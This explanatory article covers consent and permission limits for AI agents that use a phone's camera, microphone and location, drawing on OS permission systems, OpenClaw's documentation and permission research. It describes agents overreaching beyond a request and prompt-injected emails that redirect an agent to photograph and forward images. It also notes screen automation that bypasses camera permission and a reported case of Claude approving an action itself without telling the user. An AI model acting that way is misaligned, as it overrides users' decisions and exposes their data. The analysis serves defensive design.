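# Consent and Scope Limits for AI Agents That Can Use the Microphone, Camera and Location of Personal Devices

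## Participatory sensing, and how AI agents reach a device's sensors

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools on a user's behalf. When those tools include a phone or laptop, the agent can do much of what the owner can do with it, such as take a photograph, listen through the microphone or look up the device's location. Phone makers designed their permission systems around apps, most of which do a few things that a user can roughly foresee. An agent chooses which sensor to use, and when, as it works on a task, and its user may be in another room at the time. Consent and scope limits are ways to keep this sensor use within bounds people have agreed to. A simple yes or no specifies few of those bounds, so it helps to speak of a grant, which is a permission together with its conditions: which sensor, for what purpose, for how long,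 how precisely, and who receives the data.

Researchers ran into most of these difficulties in projects that gathered data through volunteers' phones, well before language models could operate a phone.

### Sensing through volunteers' phones

Participatory sensing means collecting data about places or people through sensors in devices that volunteers carry. The concept comes from the Center for Embedded Networked Sensing at the University of California, Los Angeles, where Burke, Estrin and colleagues (2006), in *Participatory Sensing*, proposed turning ordinary mobile phones into a sensor network that the public and professionals could use to "gather, analyze and share local knowledge". Engineers already knew how to build networks of dedicated sensors for science, industry and the military, but by then two billion people carried a device that could record sound and images and determine its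 location. These devices were controlled by their owners rather than by a central observer.

The proposal organised sensing into campaigns, each a series of measurements of one type of data, limited in place and time. An initiator defines the campaign, gatherers carry the phones, evaluators check the data and analysts interpret them. In one example, residents join a campaign to map noise in their neighbourhood. A small program on each phone samples the ambient sound at intervals and publishes basic statistics, and each resident chooses when and where it may sample and how precisely it reports place and time. Burke and colleagues wanted the network to enforce such choices. It might know a phone's position to within a few metres, for example, while the owner released only the zip code. Such a campaign comes close to a complete grant, since sensor, purpose, period and precision are all fixed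 before anyone takes part. In 2006, however, the architecture to support it was still under development.

The same paper allowed for two kinds of sensing. A volunteer who stands on a corner and counts diesel trucks knows about every entry because she makes it. A phone that occasionally analyses short audio samples to estimate whether its owner is in heavy traffic does so unattended. *Urban Sensing Systems: Opportunistic or Participatory?* called the first kind participatory and the second opportunistic, and the second term is still used for phones that sense by themselves. The volunteer in effect consents again with each reading, but the phone's owner consented only once, at the start, and all later sensing relies on that consent. AI agents fall awkwardly between the two, because a person asks for something but often doesn't name a sensor.

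These projects raised four problems. The first was consent, because volunteers could agree to take part without understanding what the phone would collect or what others could infer from it. The second was secondary use, where data collected for one purpose was used for another. The third was re-identification, where someone linked data back to a particular person after the organisers had removed names. The fourth was scope creep, where what a project sensed, for what purpose or by whom gradually expanded beyond what people had first agreed to.

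Problems of privacy and consent persisted as the technology matured. Marusic, Gubbi and colleagues (2014), in *Participatory Sensing*, a white paper on noise monitoring and local government in Melbourne, found that privacy risks grow as sources of information multiply, even when privacy protections are used. They treated informed consent as a goal not yet reached, and built a pilot app in which users choose among privacy levels that determine how much the phone shares. They were also concerned about privacy in shared environments, where a phone picks up other people as well as its owner. Bystanders cannot set the privacy level on someone else's device, even when it captures their voice, image or location.

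### How Android and iOS guard the sensors

Unlike the campaign, phone operating systems attach control to the app. Every Android app runs in a sandbox, a closed compartment without access to the sensors. Android Developers' *Request runtime permissions* describes how an app gets access to what is outside it. The developer first declares the permissions the app might need. When the user starts something that requires one of them, the app asks for it, and the system shows its own dialog, which the app cannot alter. A permission the user grants this way is called a runtime permission. The app must check that it still holds the permission each time it uses the sensor, because the user may have withdrawn it.

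The dialog names the permission the app wants but not the reason. Google advises developers to explain the reason beforehand on a screen of their own, but the explanation does not bind the app. So the operating system does not record or enforce purpose, which defined a participatory sensing campaign. An app with the microphone permission can use it for dictation and for anything else its code does with sound.

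Users have more control over how long access lasts. Google's *Change app permissions on your Android phone* lists three choices for location, camera and microphone: allow access only while the user is using the app, ask every time, or refuse. Only location has a further option to allow access at all times. Google introduced a one-time choice for all three sensors in Android 11, according to Android Central's *Android 11 features we love*. Users can also turn off the camera or microphone for the whole device and have the system pause unused apps.

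On Android, allowing an app to use location "while using the app" covers all foreground use. This includes times when the app is visible on the screen and times when it runs a foreground service, a task that continues under a persistent notification. A navigation app uses such a service to keep its access after the user presses the Home button or turns off the display. Any other use of location counts as background use, and since Android 10 an app must declare and request a separate permission for it.

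The current version, Android 17, reached supported Pixel phones on June 16, 2026, according to the app-building company GoodBarber, with other manufacturers following over the next months. Its changes mainly concern location. Android Developers' *Redefining location privacy* describes a button that an app can place on its own screen. Tapping it gives the app the user's precise location for the current session only. A persistent indicator now appears whenever a non-system app reads the location, as was already the case for the camera and microphone, and tapping it lists the apps that did so recently. Android used to blur an approximate location to a fixed 2 km grid, which could place only a handful of users in the same area in sparsely populated places. It now uses a larger area where fewer people live.

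Apple's system is broadly similar. iPhone apps must request access to the camera, microphone and other hardware, and users can withdraw that access for each app in the settings, according to Apple's *iPhone User Guide*. Apple's *About the orange and green indicators in your iPhone status bar* explains that, since iOS 14, an orange indicator at the top of the screen has meant that an app is using the microphone, and a green one that an app is using the camera, alone or with the microphone. Users can allow an app to access their location only while it is in use or at all times, and they grant access to their precise location separately.

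This kind of indicator shows which app is in use, but not whether a person or an agent turned on the camera. It is also of little help to someone who has left the phone in another room and is typing to the agent from a laptop.

### Routes from an agent to a sensor

A language model takes in text and other data and outputs text, so it can use a microphone or camera only through separate software. To do so, it outputs a tool call, a structured request that the software intercepts and carries out before returning the result to the model. Android Authority's *Why Android and iOS will never be enough for an AI-first smartphone* (2026) gives the example of a model that calls a fetch tool, receives a web page's contents and only then writes its summary. An agent's access to sensors therefore depends on which software carries out its tool calls and whose permission that software works under.

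The simplest case is an assistant with its own app. Anthropic's *Using voice mode* describes a mode in the Claude app in which the user taps a sound-wave icon and talks, and the model can use connected services such as Gmail and Google Calendar during the conversation. The app holds the microphone permission, so the permission dialog, the microphone indicator and the list in the device's settings all correctly identify the assistant's app.

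Screen automation lets an agent operate other apps by reading the screen and simulating taps and typing. Android has long had an accessibility interface for this, meant for screen readers and other aids for disabled people, and many automation tools have used it to get around the system's limits. *Android MCP*, a connector listed on Anthropic's *Android MCP* page and usable with any language model, offers clicks, swipes, typing and snapshots of the screen, with about two to four seconds between actions. An agent with these abilities can take a photograph without camera permission of its own by opening an app that has it and pressing the shutter there, and the operating system will attribute the photograph to the camera app. Google has begun to restrict this method. Android Authority reported that in a test version of Android 17, the optional Advanced Protection Mode stops apps that are not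 officially accessibility tools from receiving the accessibility permission. Google is also building a more orderly alternative, AppFunctions, through which apps offer chosen functions to its Gemini agent under Android's permission model. A European decision on Android addresses which other companies' agents should get comparable access.

An agent can also run on one machine and use a phone as a remote sensor, sending commands through a companion app that the phone's owner has paired with the agent. Two sets of permissions then apply, one on each machine. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, works this way.

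Finally, the agent may run in a browser, either as a web page or as a panel built into the browser's window. The operating system has usually given the whole browser access to the microphone or camera, and the browser decides which page or panel may use it. The system's dialog and indicator name the browser, and a user who once allowed access for video calls may not connect that decision with an assistant added in a later update.

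### One photograph through OpenClaw

OpenClaw's public documentation is detailed enough to follow a request from end to end. The central program, the gateway, runs on a computer and receives the user's messages from services such as Telegram or WhatsApp. A paired phone is a node, which OpenClaw's *Nodes* defines as a companion device that offers the gateway a set of commands. The operator is the person who runs the gateway, often the user in the case of a personal agent.

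Suppose the user writes, "Take a photo of the whiteboard." The gateway passes the message to the model, which responds with a tool call for the command `camera.snap` on the phone. Under OpenClaw's *Node command policy*, the gateway then checks that the phone declared the command when it connected, that the operator approved the command for this phone, and that the command is on the gateway's list of allowed commands. `camera.snap`, which OpenClaw classes as dangerous or privacy-heavy, is not on that list by default. The operator has to add it by name to the configuration file.

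If the command passes, the gateway forwards it to the phone. The camera setting in the OpenClaw app must be on, the app must be in the foreground, and the operating system must have granted the app camera permission. If any of these conditions isn't met, the command returns an error code. Otherwise, according to OpenClaw's *Camera capture*, the phone takes the photo and returns it as encoded data, compressed to stay under 5 MB. Software on the gateway side then passes the image to the agent as an attachment. OpenClaw's *Nodes and media* presents this step as the common workflow. If the model runs on a company's servers, the photo of the whiteboard leaves the user's own machines at this point.

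The rules for other commands differ a good deal. The table combines the gateway's policy with the conditions on the phone.

| Command | What it does | Gateway's starting position | Conditions on the device |
|---|---|---|---|
| `camera.snap` | Takes a photo | Operator must opt in | Camera setting on; app in foreground; system permission |
| `camera.clip` | Records video, with sound unless switched off | Operator must opt in | As for photos, plus microphone permission for sound; 60 seconds at most |
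| `screen.record` | Records the screen | Operator must opt in | Depends on the platform |
| `location.get` | Reads the position | Open | Off until the user enables it; separate setting for precision |
| `talk.ptt` commands | Start and stop push-to-talk | Open, if the device offers the talk function | Microphone permission |
| `mobile.ui` commands | Read and operate an Android screen | Open | Accessibility Control switched on |
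| `photos.latest` | Fetches recent photos | Open | System permission |

Once `camera.snap` is in the configuration file, the operator's opt-in covers every later photo under the gateway's policy. The opt-in applies to exact command names, so taking a new photo requires it but fetching the latest one from the phone's gallery does not. On an Android phone with Accessibility Control switched on, an agent could presumably open the ordinary camera app and tap its shutter without ever calling `camera.snap`. The policy sensibly limits scope creep by keeping commands added in an update to the phone's app inactive until the operator approves the wider set. Commands approved earlier keep working in the meantime.

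The gateway allows the location command, but it is off by default on the phone. OpenClaw's *Location command* describes an option to allow access while the app is in use and, only in Android versions of the app distributed outside Google's app store, an option to allow it at all times. If an Android user turns precise location off, the app reports positions on a 2 km grid with slowly shifting random offsets, even where Android itself would release the exact position. Turning it off does not retract what the phone has already sent. The same page has a guideline that agents should read the location only when the user has enabled it and "understands the scope". Code on the phone can enforce the first condition, but the second depends on the model's judgement.

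Some of the limits have more to do with engineering than with privacy. A clip can last no more than 60 seconds because a longer one would make the message too large. OpenClaw's *Node device commands* adds that the agent's tool accepts requests for clips of up to five minutes, which the phone then shortens. The 60-second cap limits what one command can capture, but it was not based on how much filming a user would accept, and it does not limit a series of clips.

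The foreground rule is stricter because it prevents a phone from taking pictures while the app is closed, but it does not cover all listening. OpenClaw's *Android app* describes Talk Mode, a continuous spoken conversation, as a type of foreground service that Android allows to keep running off screen. According to OpenClaw's *Talk client UI*, Talk Mode runs until the user turns it off or the phone disconnects. Dictation stops as soon as the app leaves the foreground.

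All of this comes from documentation, which records how the developers intend the software to behave, and those intentions changed within a single year. In May 2026, OpenClaw's *Camera capture* page listed the Android camera setting as on by default. By July it was off for new installations, but still on for people who upgraded from a version without the setting, and on for iPhones. The July page also said that the command-line tool took a picture with both the front and back cameras unless the caller chose one, to give the agent both views. The present default is a single photo. For the user with the whiteboard, the older default would also have taken a picture of whoever was holding the phone.

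### Three ways to commandeer a sensor

Even if every check in the whiteboard example works as designed, the camera may still be used for a purpose the user never agreed to. The agent may overstep, an outsider may hijack it, or the provider may use the data for something new.

An agent overreaches when it takes an action that its user's request did not call for. After photographing the whiteboard, the agent might read the phone's location to label the picture with the name of the office, or take another photo every few minutes in case the writing changes. Overreach doesn't require harmful intent, and some users would welcome it. The gateway will stop such an action only if it involves a command that the operator has not allowed, because the policy applies to commands and has no record of what the user asked for. It would help if the user, or something that stands in for the user, compared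 the action with the request.

An attacker can hijack an agent, usually through prompt injection, which is text placed in content the agent reads and then follows as an instruction. An email might tell the agent to take a photo and forward it to a stranger. The resulting tool call is identical to the one for the whiteboard, so it passes the same checks. Limits that apply regardless of what the model has read protect better in this case than the model's judgment, which is what the attack targets. The foreground rule is one such limit. Another is an entry on the gateway's deny list, which overrides every permission to use a command.

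New use by the provider, the company that supplies the model or the app, can happen without any improper command. Suppose the user asks for a photo and the agent takes it. The image is then on a server, where the company might keep it, train a model on it or pass it on. Participatory sensing projects had to deal with the same kind of secondary use. Phone permissions do not prevent it, because Android and iOS control an app's access to the camera but not what happens to a picture afterwards. Asking the owner to confirm every photo would catch many cases of overreach and a fair number of hijackings, but the company could still use the confirmed pictures however it liked.

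## Approval by the user, or by software that predicts the user's choice

The simplest safeguard against an agent that oversteps is to have the phone's owner approve each photograph, recording or location reading. The owner is best placed to decide what an agent may do with the device. But an agent may need several pieces of information for one errand, and an owner who has to approve each one has delegated very little. Some researchers therefore want software to make most of these decisions, judging each request by its context or by what the same user has allowed before.

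### Consent as a continuing negotiation

The theoretical case for asking the user comes from the research centre in Los Angeles where participatory sensing began. Katie Shilton, who worked there on the privacy of people who carry sensing phones, pointed out in *Four Billion Little Brothers?* (2009) that data about someone's exercise or exposure to air pollution also reveals that person's routines and the places they regularly go. Friends or authorities could press the person to disclose this data, and others could reuse it without permission.

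In 2009, the standard model for protecting personal data was the Codes of Fair Information Practice, a set of principles covering information that governments and corporations collect. *Designing the Personal Data Stream* (Shilton, Burke and colleagues, 2009) argued that these codes do not account for cases where individuals, rather than organisations, deploy the recording devices. A hospital can explain once what it will do with a patient's file, but a phone goes wherever its owner goes, and a location reading may be trivial at a supermarket and sensitive at a clinic.

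The group's alternative was participatory privacy regulation, where "regulation" means people's control over what others learn about them. *Achieving Participatory Privacy Regulation* (Shilton, Burke and colleagues, 2008) applies this idea in guidelines for the centre's sensing projects. A related paper, *Participatory Privacy in Urban Sensing*, describes the aim as "meaningful negotiation of personal boundaries and identities". Participants would help make decisions about privacy just as they helped with the sensing, so signing a consent form at the start would not be enough.

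The theory supports having agents ask the user repeatedly. What people are willing to share depends on where they are and who will see the data, and a permission they gave in March may not fit what they want in June. Deciding about each reading also teaches users what the agent collects, which they easily forget if they agreed only once, at installation. Predicting the user's choice also raises a moral problem that better software doesn't remove, because even a correct guess about what someone would have agreed to is not an agreement.

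Treating consent as negotiation takes a lot of attention, however. The volunteers in Los Angeles had joined a research project and had reason to think about their data, but someone who hands a task to an agent usually wants to think about the task less. Negotiation can work for agents only if each round is very short.

### The camera button as the permission

In *User-Driven Access Control* (2012), Roesner, Kohno and colleagues at the University of Washington and Microsoft showed how to make approval almost instantaneous by inferring it from what the user does anyway. Someone who presses a camera button wants a picture, so their design treats the press as permission. At the time, Android listed an app's permissions when the user installed it, which was too early for people to judge them. iPhones showed a prompt the first time an app tried to use a resource. By then the user had often already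 decided, so the prompt seemed pointless and taught people to dismiss prompts in general.

An app reserves a space on its screen, and the system places its own camera button there. A resource monitor, the only program with access to the camera, controls the button. When the user presses it, the monitor takes one picture and passes it to the app. The app never controls the camera, so it cannot save the permission for later, when the phone may be pointing at something else. For a task such as navigation, the permission lasts until the user stops the session or closes the app. Some apps need two resources at once, for example to label a photo with its location, so the system offers a combined button. Only the system's makers can add new combinations, because otherwise an app that needed just the camera could display a button that granted access to every resource.

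All this depends on the press being genuine. In the team's prototype, apps could not draw over the button, and it became active only after it had been fully visible in one place for 200 milliseconds. The delay stopped an app from moving the button under a finger already on its way down. The operating system also accepted input only from physical devices such as the touchscreen, and no app could generate input for another.

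To see how many apps could work this way, Roesner and colleagues examined 100 popular Android apps in November 2011 and found 143 uses of sensitive resources. In 62% of these, the app needed access only once or for a session, in direct response to a user's action. With a few additions, such as a button for scheduling regular access, 95 of the 100 apps could do without permanent access. All 14 microphone uses followed a user's action. Only about half of the 43 location uses did, and 11 of the 43 served purposes unrelated to the app's main function, such as advertising.

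The design also matched what people expected. The team surveyed 186 people, most of them men and nearly all of them smartphone users. Most thought an app could not, and should not, be able to use the camera before they pressed the relevant button. They were less strict about location. Most believed apps could read it without any action from the user, although most also thought apps should not.

This answers the complaint about prompts well, because the user approves each use without seeing a dialog. A later paper, *User Interactions and Permission Use on Android*, similarly suggests that resources which apps mostly use interactively may need no separate dialog, while background use should have its own authorisation. The location button in Android 17 applies much the same idea, 14 years on.

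### How an agent breaks the link

An agent that works by screen automation presses the camera button itself, so the press no longer shows that anybody wanted a picture. An operating system could refuse simulated presses, as the 2012 prototype did, but then the agent could not take a photograph its user asked for. An agent that works by tool calls, as OpenClaw does with `camera.snap`, takes the picture without pressing a button.

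In Roesner and colleagues' design, the operating system could also treat the spoken words "Take a picture" as permission for one picture, without a button. This works because the phrase has a single meaning and comes straight from the user through the microphone. People tend to give agents goals instead. "Is the parcel still outside?" requires a camera but doesn't mention one. "Find me somewhere to eat" may require the phone's location, unless the user is planning a trip to another city. The request may also come from a laptop through a chat service, and then the phone's operating system has no evidence of who wrote it. A single request can also lead to dozens of sensor readings, rather than the one picture that a button press produced.

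Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, in *PAuth*, propose that the user's request replace the button as the way to give permission. Submitting a task would authorise only the operations that the task implies. Common authorisation systems can give an agent a general power to make bank transfers, whereas a request to send $100 to Bob should authorise only that transfer. By the same logic, a request for a photo of the whiteboard would authorise one photo and no other use of the camera. The user would not have to do anything extra. But a request, unlike a button, has no fixed meaning, and with an agent, software will generally have to interpret it. This version of user approval therefore still depends on how well software can judge what a user wants.

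### Judging a request by its context

Contextual integrity, a theory of privacy developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, offers a way to structure that judgement. It explains why people may object to the spread of information they willingly shared. Patients tell their doctor about an illness and expect the doctor to consult a specialist, but they would object if the doctor told their employer. Both disclosures contain the same information, but only the first fits the norms of medical care.

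The theory describes a flow of information by its sender, its recipient, its subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the condition on which the sender passes it on, such as confidentiality. A flow is appropriate if it follows the norms of its setting, and changing just one of these five elements can make it inappropriate.

Suppose a user writes to an agent, "Let Maya know when I'll get to the restaurant." The agent reads the phone's location every few minutes and sends Maya an expected arrival time.

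| Element | In this request | A change that could make it inappropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The user's agent | An advertising company that bought the data |
| Recipient | Maya | The restaurant's booking service |
| Subject | The user | The user's daughter, who shares her position with the family |
| Type of information | Time of arrival | The full route, with a stop at a clinic |
| Condition of transfer | The user asked for it, for this trip | The updates continue after dinner |

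An ordinary location permission does not distinguish between most of these cases, because it controls which app may read the position, not whether the app sends it to Maya or to the booking service. Applying the five elements also shows that the company that runs the agent's model is another recipient if it receives the position, which may happen before Maya receives anything. Software that checks only the message to Maya would miss this second flow.

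*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) argues for judging an agent's actions by their context. Whether it is right to delete an email, for example, depends on what the email contains, whether the aim is to clear out junk or to erase something sensitive, and whether the address is for work or private use. Fixed rules and user confirmation were imperfect but tolerable while computers could do only a few things in a few settings. Agents act in too many settings for any list of rules written in advance to cover them all.

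Another advantage of contextual judgement over the button is that it can take account of people other than the user. The user may be happy to share the daughter's location, but the information is about her, and the norms of family life protect her too. Software could also approve harmless requests without asking, so that the user only has to consider the doubtful ones.

But the theory assumes that a setting has norms, and many norms for agents that read sensors have yet to form. For example, there is no established custom for how often an assistant may check its user's location. The software must also recognise the setting. To tell dinner with a friend from a meeting with a stranger, it may have to read the user's messages or calendar, so protecting one kind of data may require access to others.

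### Predicting the user's answer

Software can avoid the question of general norms by estimating what a particular user would say. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) built such a predictor in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*. Their co-author Roesner had earlier designed the camera button so that users approved each use by their own action. The team argues that agents need too many pieces of data for users to decide on each one, and that users cannot decide at installation because nobody knows yet what the agent will need.

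They first ran a study to test whether people's choices are regular enough to predict. They recruited 205 adults in the United States, discarding two for invalid responses, and asked them to train an imaginary personal assistant. In each of 20 questions, the assistant requested certain data for a task. Participants could tell it to always share the data, share it but ask next time, withhold it but ask next time, or never share it. In a quarter of the questions, the assistant also requested data that the task did not require, and participants were warned that this might happen. The scenarios came from eight areas of life, including travel, health, finance and the smart home.

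Many participants shared more than they needed to. None gave the appropriate answer for every item, and when they mistook unneeded data for necessary data, they agreed to share it about 78% of the time. They were more careful where more was at stake, choosing "always share" for 56% of entertainment data and 22% of financial data. Choices also varied by tool within a single area. For travel, participants gave standing permission for 44% of requests involving their calendar but only 18% of those involving cloud storage, which in these scenarios held documents such as passport scans.

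Despite these differences, participants' choices were fairly regular. About 85% of participants either allowed everything or refused everything for entertainment and the smart home, compared with between 32% and 44% for shopping, finance and travel. Two participants who faced the same requests usually agreed on at least 60% of the items.

The predictor uses both patterns. One part works like a film recommendation service, finding users whose earlier answers resemble this user's and predicting that their answers will match again. Another part gives a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, the user's earlier decisions, age range, education and attitudes to AI and privacy, and the model returns a decision with a confidence score. The combined version adds the most reliable recommendations to the language model's input.

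The combined predictor matched the user's answer on 85.1% of the questions held back for testing. Without a history of the user's decisions, its accuracy was 66.9%, and adding the user's decisions from one to four queries raised this by 10.8 percentage points. Wu and colleagues also tried a version that decided only when its confidence was high. This version was right 94.4% of the time but covered only 25.9% of requests.

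To see what these percentages mean in practice, suppose an agent makes 40 requests for data a day and the predictor performs as it did in the study.

| Version of the predictor | Accuracy | Requests it decides | Wrong decisions | Requests left to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No history of the user | 66.9% | 40 | About 13 | None |
| History from one to four queries | 77.7% | 40 | About 9 | None |
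| Full history | 85.1% | 40 | About 6 | None |
| Full history, high confidence only | 94.4% | About 10 | Fewer than 1 | About 30 |

If people allow and refuse requests in the same proportions as in the study, about four of the six wrong decisions a day would withhold something the user was willing to share, and two would share something the user wanted to withhold. Withholding too much is mostly a nuisance, since the user can notice and correct it. But a location sent to the wrong person cannot be taken back, and two cases of oversharing a day add up to about 60 a month.

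Wu and colleagues reply that the predictor could decide only when its confidence is high and pass the other cases to the user. They suggest setting a separate confidence threshold for each user or area of life, and leaving out kinds of data on which people disagree widely. This is a reasonable answer to the problem of errors, but at the strictest setting the user would still face about 30 decisions a day instead of 40. A looser threshold would mean fewer prompts and more mistakes, and the right balance probably depends on the data. Six errors in 40 may be acceptable for a favourite film but would not be for the microphone.

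The accuracy figures also somewhat overstate how well the predictor works. The test counted only "always" and "never" answers, which participants chose for fewer than half of the requests. For the rest, they wanted the assistant to ask again, as the theory of participatory privacy predicts, and the predictor was not scored on those requests. About 69% of the decisions in the test were permissions, so a program that allowed everything would have been right slightly more often than the predictor without a history. It would also have granted every request that participants refused, whereas the predictor granted 31% of them.

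The predictor's accuracy varied widely between users, averaging 97.6% for the fifth with the best results and 69.7% for the fifth with the worst. It did no better than chance for one person, who shared freely in some areas of life and refused in others. People who draw careful distinctions are the hardest to predict, and a mistake is likely to matter most for them.

The evidence is even weaker for sensors. The study covered information that an agent already holds or can get from other services, not live readings, and the researchers grouped similar types together, such as address and location. A home address on file is very different from a record of someone's movements through the day. Travel history is perhaps the closest type to such a record, and the predictor was right about it only 63.2% of the time. The study took each participant about 18 minutes, so it could show that people are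 consistent within one sitting, but not that they would give the same answers three months later. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that preferences change with circumstances, and they present the predictor as a proof of concept.

### Comparing ways to involve the user

Many designs fall between asking the user every time and never asking. In *Janus*, Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) built a platform for comparing them. They implemented six permission assistants, which give the user different roles, and ran them in three scenarios. The paper illustrates the difficulty with an agent that manages an inbox and receives a request to forward the details of a family reunion. Perhaps only the user can tell whether the sender is a relative.

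User input made the systems considerably more private and secure, and help from AI could reduce the mental effort of deciding. No design was best in every scenario. Brigham and colleagues used three simulated users rather than real people, some realistic enough to show the effects of permission fatigue, the tendency to approve without looking after too many prompts. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how the designs perform under given habits than of which habits people have.

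One of the six assistants turns a single decision into a broader rule so that the user does not have to decide again. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports that its own participants mostly set their standing rules to "ask", and that in the simulations a rule that suited one case did not always suit a later one. A rule about location could easily have the same problem. A user who lets the agent share their location with a courier on Monday has not agreed to share it with every courier, let alone with one who calls while the user is at a hospital.

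### What researchers propose and what companies sell

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 proposals for letting users set an agent's permissions and compares them with five commercial agents. It sorts the systems by how they specify, derive and enforce a policy, meaning the rules the agent must follow.

In the example of dinner with Maya, the user might specify a policy by writing, "Share my arrival time with Maya until I get there." The system then has to derive an internal rule, for example that the agent may read the location, may send only a time, may send it only to Maya, and must stop on arrival. It enforces that rule by checking what the agent tries to do. An error at any step can make the policy fail, even if the other steps are done correctly. If the derived rule omits the end of the trip, the agent can go on reporting the user's whereabouts after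 dinner, even though the system enforces the rule perfectly.

Some proposals let users specify a policy by writing ordinary language, choosing from a short menu such as "always", "once" and "never", or writing structured rules. Five others, including Tsai and Bagdasarian's, predict the policy from the request or other context without asking the user. A system may use the policy exactly as it stands or have a language model translate it. Some systems then rely on another model to catch violations, some ask the user, and some use deterministic enforcement, in which ordinary code checks the agent's actions.

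Michael and Roesner looked in particular for proposals that require little work from the user, give policies a formal basis, and enforce them deterministically. Twelve proposals reduced the user's work, eleven had some formal basis, and twelve used deterministic enforcement, but none had all three strengths. Natural language is easy for users but hard to turn into exact rules, and few people want to learn the formal languages that would make rules exact. Michael and Roesner still think a system with all three strengths is feasible, because several proposals already combine two.

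In the early summer of 2026, the commercial agents studied (Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes) tended either to ask the user constantly or to leave the decision to a language model that the user could hardly see or control. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action that fell under a permission, apparently with no way to approve anything in advance. Its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings. Codex had a clearly marked automatic review that was off by default, but users could switch it on only for all tools in a session at once.

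Claude offered three settings for each tool: always allow, block, and "Needs approval". Under "Needs approval", it sometimes created an email draft without asking. The browser's log marked the action as needing no approval, and when researchers asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their request. They reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July. The inference was arguably correct, since someone who asks for a draft presumably wants one. But the user had chosen to make that decision, and the app didn't tell them that a model had made it instead. This is a serious objection to automatic approval even when the decision is right, because users can't correct decisions they don't know about.

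Wang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after surveying 59 papers, 21 production systems and 26 security plug-ins. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) summarises their work as finding that current mechanisms make users choose between approval fatigue and an agent they can't control.

Michael and Roesner gave the chatbots access to a Gmail account and the desktop agents access to a folder of files. They did not test sensors, so their results do not show how the same products would handle a microphone, a camera or a phone's location. A mistake with a sensor could be harder to repair, because an unwanted recording has already captured whoever was speaking, whereas the user can delete an unwanted draft before anyone reads it.

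### Taking a permission back

If consent is a continuing negotiation, people must be able to withdraw it, so Michael and Roesner also tried to revoke the permissions they had given. They could not revoke Claude Cowork's access to a folder from within the app. A new session started without that access, but an older session stayed in the app's history and still had access when they reopened it. As far as they could tell, the only ways to revoke access permanently were to use the operating system's controls, where these existed, or to remove the app.

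Phone settings are a better remedy, but they block the entire app's access to a sensor. Someone who wants the agent to stop sharing their location with Maya but keep using it for directions needs a control inside the agent.

Research prototypes were often worse than the products in this respect. Only six of the 21 proposals clearly allowed users to change or revoke a permission later, and two of the six allowed it only between sessions. Another two updated their policies based on the user's decisions, with no way for the user to prevent or reverse the updates. Users need such a control even more when a predictor learns from their past choices, since one careless approval can influence many later decisions. Wu and colleagues say a complete system would have to let users revoke permissions and correct the predictor.

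Revoking a permission may also fail to end an agent's access, because another permission may cover the same data. This can happen in *AC4A* (2026), one of the proposals in the survey, where a user can write a request, such as one to grant access to the calendar for July, and a language model turns it into a formal permission for the user to review. The system leaves it to the user to keep track of overlapping permissions. If someone lets an agent read their location "this week" for a delivery and "whenever I'm travelling" for directions, then cancels the delivery permission while on a train, the agent can still read their location.

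## Limits built into the device and the path of the data

User approval and software prediction both depend on a correct judgement at the moment an agent tries to use a sensor. Limits built into the device or the path of the data also require judgement, but people can make the decision in advance, and hardware or ordinary code then applies it the same way every time. If a cover blocks the camera, a hijacked agent cannot photograph the room, and if a recording never leaves the phone, no company can find a new use for it.

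Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, explain why a language model is a poor substitute for such code. A model that refuses 99% of improper requests still lets 1% through, and attackers can search for the inputs that work. Nobody can prove that a language model will always enforce a rule, as engineers sometimes can for a conventional program. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, therefore suggest treating the model as an operating system treats an untrusted user. The model may request actions, and separate software decides whether to carry them out. On this view, security advice in an agent's written instructions is not a limit, because only the model applies it and text that the model reads later can override it. OpenClaw's guideline that agents should read the location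 only when the user understands the scope is advice of this kind.

### Limits on what a sensor captures

Least privilege is the principle that a program should have only the access its task requires. An agent asked to photograph a whiteboard would get access to the camera but not the location, so it could not label the picture with the name of the office, even if that seemed helpful. The principle suits phone apps fairly well, because an app does a fixed set of things and its developer can list the permissions in advance. It is harder to apply to an agent, because the permissions it needs depend on the task the user gives it.

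Christodorescu and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has to post a comment on one page of GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The agent needs to open that page and write in one box. If the user then asks for a summary of the page, the agent needs different access, and by now it may have read text written by a stranger. Erasing its memory and working out new permissions would be safe, but the agent would lose what it had learned. The main difficulty with least privilege for agents is therefore determining how little access is enough for each task.

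Permissions that expire protect people who forget what they have allowed. If a user shares their location for a delivery, access ends with the delivery even if they never cancel it. Expiry limits scope creep over time, but not what the agent collects before the deadline. It can also interrupt a legitimate task. If an agent is watching for a parcel all afternoon and its camera permission ends at two o'clock, it will either fail or have to ask again, and asking again adds to the prompts that the limit was supposed to make unnecessary.

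Caps on duration and precision reduce what each use of a sensor can reveal. A duration cap has to apply to the whole task, unlike OpenClaw's 60-second limit on each clip. Precision caps work best where rough data is enough, as with a weather forecast, which needs the user's town but not their street.

People seem able to choose such caps sensibly when they can see their own data. Brush, Krumm and Scott (2010), in *Exploring End User Preferences for Location Obfuscation*, had 32 people from 12 households collect GPS data for two months, then showed them visualisations of it. The participants largely understood how five ways of obscuring the data related to their own privacy concerns. Obscuring location data makes it less accurate, and Mun, Shilton and colleagues (2009), in *Personal Data Vault*, warned that protecting privacy might require distorting the data so much that a service could no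 longer use it. They looked instead for the smallest sample of readings that would leave the service's conclusions nearly unchanged.

Foreground-only capture prevents an app from using a sensor while it is closed. This rule is useful for ordinary apps because an open app suggests that someone is looking at it. It suits agents less well because people often delegate a task so that they can put the phone down. Under a strict version, an agent could watch for a parcel only if its app stayed on the screen all afternoon. If the user left the phone on a table with the app open, the rule would still allow capture even though nobody was looking.

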